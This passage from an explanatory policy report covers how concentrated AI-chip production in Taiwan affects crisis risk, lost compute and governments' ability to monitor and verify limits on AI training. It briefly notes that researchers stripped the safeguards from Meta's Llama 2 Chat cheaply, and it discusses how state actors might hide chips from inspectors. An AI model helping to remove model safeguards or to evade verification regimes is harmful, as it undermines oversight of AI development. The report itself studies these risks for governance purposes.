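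Washington would have few ways to limit the damage once a crisis began. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin et al., 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, or structured role-play, run for the research institute RAND. US government and congressional officials, along with people from industries that use chips, responded to two scenarios. In the first, China unified with Taiwan peacefully, and in the second it met resistance. The United States fared badly in both. Helping Taiwan resist risked economic turmoil that would last long enough to become politically unsustainable.

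The exercise assumed that nobody had built replacement factories beforehand. That was nearly true in 2023, but TSMC's first Arizona fab has since opened. Most of the players also didn't know how long replacing Taiwan's output would take. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how unprepared officials were than of how a real crisis would end.

### How much compute the world would lose

Suppose the world's additions of compute normally grow *g*-fold a year, and a crisis leaves only a share *s* of the expected supply. After *t* years, the stock of chips as a share of what it would have been is:

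remaining share = *g*^(−*t*) + (1 − *g*^(−*t*)) × *s*

If the world had AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, 2.5-fold annual growth would bring the total to 50 million after one year. If a Taiwan crisis stopped 90% of new supply, only 3 million of the expected 30 million H100-equivalents would arrive. The total would then be 23 million, or 46% of what it would have been without the crisis.

| Supply that continues | After one year | After two years |
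|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 24% |
| 20% | 52% | 33% |
| 50% | 70% | 58% |

If Arizona supplied 20% of the world's AI chips and all other production stopped, the world would have 26 million H100e after a year, so doubling the surviving supply from 10% to 20% would help little. TSMC's foreign fabs might reach about that share around 2030, but their dies would be useless to AI developers without packaging and memory from outside Taiwan. If growth in the world's stock of AI chips had slowed to 1.5-fold a year by then, the same interruption would leave 73% of the expected stock after a year, because each year's new chips would be a smaller share of the total.

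The formula leaves out wear, which would make little difference in the first year. If 5% of the older chips failed whether or not there was a crisis, the 46% would become 45%. It also leaves out chips already on their way to customers, which would lessen the impact in the first few months. The two-year figures assume that the surviving factories grow as fast as the whole industry would have, which is probably optimistic.

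The loss can also be measured as a delay. If the stock normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a stock at 46% of its expected size is about ten months behind schedule. If 20% of supply continued, the delay would be about nine months.

If the fabs in Taiwan never reopened, the delay would be much longer. A new fab usually takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). AI companies might recover sooner than phone makers, because AI chips use such a small share of leading-edge wafers that Samsung and Intel would have enough capacity if they gave AI priority. But chip designers would still have to rework their products for a different process, which takes a year or more, and then find a replacement for TSMC's packaging.

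The biggest developers could also keep growing for a time by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. A developer with 10% could double its compute twice without any increase in the world total, if it could pay enough. Start-ups and universities would then find it even harder to get chips.

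Companies could still train frontier models during a shortage, because one training run uses such a small share of the world's chips, but the research behind those models would slow. Under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, a developer with 46% of the research compute it had expected would advance about 70% as fast.

### Whether dependence on Taiwan prevents war

Many people in Taiwan and the United States speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that China won't attack Taiwan because it needs the island's chips too, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it can't do without them. The second part can look like a danger to Americans, and Goldstein (2026) warns against it in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

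Trade alone is weak protection against invasion. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large energy sales to Europe, and it redirected many of its exports afterward. Pham and Scholten argue that the type of trade matters more than the amount. An invader can pump oil from captured wells, but it can't run a captured TSMC without the company's foreign suppliers. In their view, the deterrent comes from the whole supplier network, including ASML, and not just from the fabs.

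Their argument applies if China wants to use the fabs, but China could also attack to deny them to the United States. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were about to build AI of enormous military and economic value, they might want to cut off the supply of chips even if that closed every fab in Taiwan, and the fragility of a captured fab would then not deter them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect rival powers to see such AI as a near-existential threat that leaves little time to react.

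Export controls make this second motive stronger. Pham and Scholten discuss Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. China can't buy TSMC's best AI chips, so its AI industry has less to lose from a war than it did before 2022. Taiwan is also using its position in the chip industry to move its trade away from China, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025).

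An attack could still do great damage to the rest of China's economy, as the Bloomberg and Epoch AI estimates show. It would also carry a high risk of a wider war, for a gain of perhaps a year or two in AI. Chinese leaders would be seriously tempted only if they believed China would stay behind permanently. That belief is less likely now that Chinese developers are only months behind.

Chips may not be central to Beijing's decision on whether to seize Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* points out that the Communist Party wanted unification long before modern AI existed. Chinese regulators have also considered barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC, which would be an odd policy if the government planned to seize Taiwan for its fabs.

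Moving fabs abroad would reduce what China could gain by stopping production in Taiwan. If half of the world's AI chips came from elsewhere, a one-year interruption would leave 70% of the expected compute instead of 46%. The move could also weaken the shield, because the United States would have less to lose by staying out of a war, but it could also make intervening easier, because a war would disrupt less of the US chip supply. Martin and colleagues argue that whichever side can better withstand a loss of Taiwan's chips has the advantage, and they recommend moving some production out of Taiwan for that reason.

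The years before the new fabs open may be the riskiest, since a government that wanted to cut off American AI would do better to act while Taiwan still made most of the chips. Taiwan's position will probably change little before 2030 because of TSMC's construction schedule. The schedule also makes it very unlikely that the United States will have half of the world's chip manufacturing by 2029, which President Trump has said he expects.

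Factories in Arizona would also suffer in a war with China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, as do most of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). AI servers also contain many simple chips for tasks such as controlling power, and Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would stop exporting them. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes full American self-sufficiency as unrealistic. It recommends stockpiling important minerals and having chipmakers approve second suppliers in advance, both of which would be quicker than building new fabs.

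Moving chip production out of Taiwan would probably affect the damage from a war more than the likelihood of one, because Beijing has reasons to want Taiwan that don't depend on where chips are made.

### War as a delay to advanced AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to put a number on the chance that war would delay advanced AI. They were forecasting "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labour or less. Assuming that the world was otherwise on course to build it by 2043, they gave a severe war by 2042 a 40% chance and, if one came, a 75% chance of pushing the AI past that date:

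0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 40% figure mainly on other people's forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan. A group of forecasters with strong records had put the risk at 14% over five years, which becomes 36% over fifteen if it stays constant (1 − 0.86³). On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate in May 2023 was a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then allowed for the possibility that progress in AI would make war more likely.

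"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the chances of ten conditions and gets a 0.4% probability of transformative AGI by that year. With no risk of war, the estimate would still be only about 0.6%.

Critics of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that multiplying so many separate guesses nearly always gives a tiny number. They also pointed out that the war estimate assumes another of the paper's conditions has been met, that enormous numbers of new chip factories have been built, and that Taiwan would probably matter much less in such a world. One of the paper's two authors accepted that the figure might be too high for this reason.

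Others pointed out that Samsung and Intel weren't far behind TSMC. The reply was that losing TSMC would still delay advanced AI by a few years, because designers would have to adapt their chips and manufacturers build new fabs, but wouldn't prevent it. This estimate also depended on the assumption that Nvidia couldn't outbid Apple for the remaining capacity. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI chip designers can now outbid phone companies, so the delay might be shorter.

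A war might speed up AI development if governments responded with a crash programme. In the discussion *transformative agi by 2043 is less than 1 likely*, one participant gave perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war started by about 2030. An early war would leave time to rebuild the industry with far more public money.

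The estimate also depends heavily on when advanced AI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it near the end of their twenty-year period, if at all, and advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to reduce the estimate substantially. AI has advanced much faster since 2023 than they expected. For someone who now expects transformative AGI in about five years, multiplying the 14% risk of conflict by the same 75% chance of a delay gives about 10%, a third of the original estimate.

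## What concentrated supply lets governments do

AI development relies on a few chip factories, which makes it vulnerable to a crisis in Taiwan but also easier to govern. Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips, so a government that can track those chips or stop their sale has some control over who builds advanced AI.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for using that control. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, which AI developers also need, because compute can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and it comes from few suppliers.

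A large AI data centre is detectable because it needs so much power and cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, but can't measure talent this way. Because so few companies make AI chips, governments could track each chip from the factory. They could leave ordinary computers alone, since fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were data-centre AI chips.

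### What governments do with this power in 2026

The simplest thing concentrated supply lets governments do is count AI chips. An international register could record where every chip goes, but none exists. Norway requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South*. The method in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* records which types of AI chip cloud companies offer in each country, but not how many. Building fabs in more countries wouldn't make counting much harder if TSMC owned them, because its records would cover its fabs in Phoenix as well as those in Tainan. Counting chips from SMIC or Huawei would require China's cooperation.

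Governments could also license large training runs, though none is publicly known to do so. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The developer must notify the European Commission and manage the risks, but doesn't need permission to train. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California passed a law with the same threshold later that year. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a rule with that threshold would not cover them.

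A government can license training wherever it has authority over the developer or the data centre, so it matters little who made the chips unless the chips themselves enforce the licence. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would slow down or stop when a digital licence expired, and training runs that could start only after several parties had approved them. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and buyers who disliked the controls would look for a supplier that left them out. Hackers might also learn to shut the chips down. Sastry and colleagues think such measures may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

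Governments most often use concentrated supply to refuse sales, through export controls on chips, chipmaking machines and minerals. This power would also weaken the most if production spread to rival countries, because a buyer refused by one supplier would need only one other willing to sell.

Governments could also use the supply chain to verify an international agreement on AI. No country has yet agreed to limit training, so this use remains theoretical.

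### What inspectors could find

Several researchers have drafted international agreements to limit AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring much smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. It concludes that inspectors could probably track new chips and monitor known data centres, but would struggle to find hidden ones.

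In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. Large sites have cooling towers, which look out of place on a small building, but a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government hiding a site could also make it harder to recognise.

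The table combines these findings with the earlier training arithmetic.

| Limit on training (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Chance of finding the site from space |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | Very low, since four containers would hold them |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | Low |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | Good, unless the site is well hidden |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | Very high |

A violator willing to wait longer could complete a larger run than the table indicates. With 10,000 H100s, it could perform 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months.

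Chips that companies have already bought are a further problem, because an agreement would start with uncertainty about who owns some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each was about as fast as an H100, those chips could carry out 30 runs of 10^26 operations at once, though they are probably scattered among many owners.

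A developer that wanted to cheat might not need a large hidden site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a training run on a monitored one. To catch this, inspectors would have to review the code for large runs as well as measure their size.

### One supplier country, then three

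If one country made all the world's AI chips, it would have to sign any international ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, because it would control the supply of new chips. Countries that already have large clusters, which today include at least the United States and China, would also have to sign, because their existing chips would keep running. Countries with few chips could stay out, since the supplier could refuse to sell to them.

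The supplier could cheat most easily. At Nvidia's estimated 2026 rate of production, 32,000 H100e is about half a day's output. A fab could hide that many by reporting working dies as defective. If 72% of its dies worked and it reported 71%, it could keep dies for about 320,000 H100e off the records in a year, enough for ten forbidden runs at once. Inspectors would need to watch die testing and check that the fab destroyed the rejects.

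They could also compare the records of different suppliers. A Blackwell GPU needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if South Korean companies shipped 800,000 stacks for Blackwells and the packaging plant declared only 90,000 GPUs, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 80,000 stacks. This check is possible today because no country makes every part of a leading AI chip.

If inspectors compared the records every month, they might notice missing chips within a month or two. Installing the chips takes weeks or months, and the training run takes another three months, so the other countries would probably learn of the cheating before the model was finished. They could then stop sending memory, machines and spare parts to the supplier.

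Suppose three countries that distrust each other all made complete AI chips, including the memory. All three would have to sign the agreement, because any one of them could train in secret or sell chips to a country outside it. They could no longer check one country's chip production against another's memory sales. Each would want inspectors it trusted inside the other two countries' fabs, where the inspectors would see trade secrets and perhaps military work.

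If a country refused to admit inspectors, the first sign of cheating would probably be a new data centre, several months after the chips left the factory. If the country spread training over four linked sites of 8,000 H100s each, the first sign might be a whistleblower or the finished model. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but it is becoming easier.

The other two countries would also have fewer ways to respond. They couldn't cut off chip supplies to a country that made its own, so they would have to choose between sanctions, force and resuming their own training. The agreement would probably last only while all three thought they were better off with it.

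The real world is still much closer to having one supplier, since China makes so few AI chips. China's small output also makes cheating easier to notice, since 32,000 H100e is about two weeks' production for Huawei. But China would have to admit inspectors to its fabs, and the United States would have to let China check American data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss how the two countries would verify each other's compliance, which may well be the hardest part.

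### Who gets to decide

These controls would give a few governments and companies power over everyone else's AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that large companies might persuade regulators to shut out competitors, that governments might use their powers against critics, and that information developers had to report could leak to rivals. They recommend exempting consumer hardware, reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and allowing appeals to the courts.

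Companies already have some of this power. Marciniak argues that a technology company's terms of service can work like private law, and is most concerned about important, hard-to-replace services whose providers make decisions in secret and offer no real appeal. A start-up that can't get chips during a shortage is in much the same position as the users of those services.

Most countries have little say because they host few chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the places where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered Nvidia's AI chips in October 2023, and divided countries into three groups.

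| Group | Countries | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| "Compute North", with chips suited to training | 17, including the United States and China | Which models developers may train there |
| "Compute South", with older chips suited to running models | 13 | Which models companies may run there |
| "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in these clouds | All others | Neither |

Taiwan was in the Compute South, even though TSMC made nearly all the leading AI chips. Its one cloud location with AI chips offered only Nvidia's V100, which was released in 2017. Taiwan could interrupt the world's supply of AI chips, but it had little control over what anyone trained.

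The census is now old, and it leaves out private clusters and Google's TPUs. It also placed Malaysia in the Compute South, before companies such as Aolani began filling data centres there. A later count, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found that most countries still had no AI chips, while 33 had some and 24 of those could support training.

Hosting chips doesn't guarantee control over them either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by value. Some American laws apply to these companies wherever their servers are, so the US government could demand data from a data centre they run in Europe or restrict customers' access to it. The data end in 2024. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an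 operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the true American share could be well above 48%.

### What countries without chips can do

The quickest option for governments is to buy "sovereign AI" services, which promise customers more control over their data and hardware. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase domestic control, but often replace one form of dependence with another. A government that runs its own data centre may still need Nvidia for software updates and the next generation of chips.

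Brookings (2026) considers full self-sufficiency impractical and recommends alliances and a mix of suppliers. It also advises governments to insist on common technical standards, so that they can move their work to another supplier if one cuts them off. Such standards make sense for cloud services, which have several providers, but they help less with leading AI chips, because a country that switches from Nvidia to AMD still depends on TSMC.

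Countries can also pool their money to buy chips. The LUMI supercomputer in Finland, a joint European project, has 11,912 AMD GPUs. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that even a modest shared reserve of compute makes a country's rules more credible, because a foreign provider can ignore the rules of a country that has no alternative. Ten countries that contributed 300 chips each would have 3,000, as many as Mistral used to train Large 3. At $35,000 a chip, each country would pay about $10 million, plus its share of the building and power, and the countries would have to agree on whose work to run first.

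The cheapest option is to download an open-weight model and adapt it. Gomes argues that this is one of the few realistic ways for poorer countries to gain some control over AI, because smaller models run on ordinary servers. Chips are also becoming less of an obstacle to using AI. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. But a country that relies on open-weight models needs foreign developers to keep releasing them, and most of the best ones now come from China.

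Open weights also make models harder to control, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Gomes proposes that chips record or limit what people do with the models. That might reduce misuse, but it would give chip designers, and the governments that regulate them, a new kind of power over the countries that open-weight models are supposed to make more independent.

Some experts want to help smaller countries take part in making hardware as well. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in Europe in early 2025 where participants warned that high costs and export controls were shutting smaller economies out of the chip industry. Their proposals included funding for open-source hardware. Free designs would make a chip cheaper to develop, but a country would still need a foundry to make it.

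### Whether cheaper training makes these controls useless

Better algorithms weaken any limit based on the number of operations. If they continue to cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so it could reach that capability in about eight months. For a capability that takes 10^27 operations today, the wait would be about two years. More efficient chips will shorten these times by fitting more compute into a building too small for satellites to recognise.

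Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would soon be looking for clusters of a few hundred chips. Some dangerous capabilities may already need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. Researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the largest developers benefit from better algorithms too. If one developer has 100 times as much compute as another and both adopt the same improvement, the first still has 100 times as much. Governments could therefore keep some control over the most capable models, even as matching last year's capabilities takes less compute. They might use the time before the newest capabilities spread to prepare defences, for example by having the most capable models find and fix software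 flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

Controlling the largest owners of compute may be enough if only the most advanced AI is dangerous. If the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone design a virus, the controls only delay it.

Sastry and colleagues expected the compute needed for a frontier model to keep rising, but Kaplan, describing Anthropic's training runs, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without a run larger than 10^26 operations. If so, limiting single runs to that size would not restrain the leading developers. Governments would have to monitor each developer's total compute, including what it uses for experiments. They could still do this while AI chips came from few suppliers, but they would have to examine much more of a company's private research.

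### Whether concentration calms or sharpens rivalry

Concentrated supply could restrain the United States and China because each can hurt the other. The United States can restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and China can restrict exports of gallium and rare earths. A war over Taiwan would badly damage both economies. Each side can also estimate the other's strength more easily when most chips come from a few known factories, so each is less likely to assume the worst.

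Concentrated supply could also worsen the rivalry between the United States and China. Akimitsu draws on the theory of "weaponised interdependence", which holds that a country controlling the centre of a network can cut off its rivals and learn about them from what passes through it. The targeted country then has a strong reason to build its own network. China's efforts to replace American technology fit this pattern.

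The record so far supports both views. Each government has answered the other's restrictions with its own, but both have also suspended some of their harshest measures. *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) found that the rivalry was not the main influence on the shape of American and Chinese cloud companies' global networks.

Mutual dependence seems more likely to keep the peace than one-sided dependence. American export controls have made dependence in AI more one-sided, so China's AI industry now has less to lose from a crisis over Taiwan than America's does.

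An agreement to limit AI training would be easiest to verify now, while China makes few AI chips. But if it also capped chip production, signing now would leave China far behind the United States for as long as the agreement lasted, so Chinese leaders have a reason to wait. By the 2040s they might be able to negotiate as equals, but each country would then have a complete supply chain of its own for the other to inspect.
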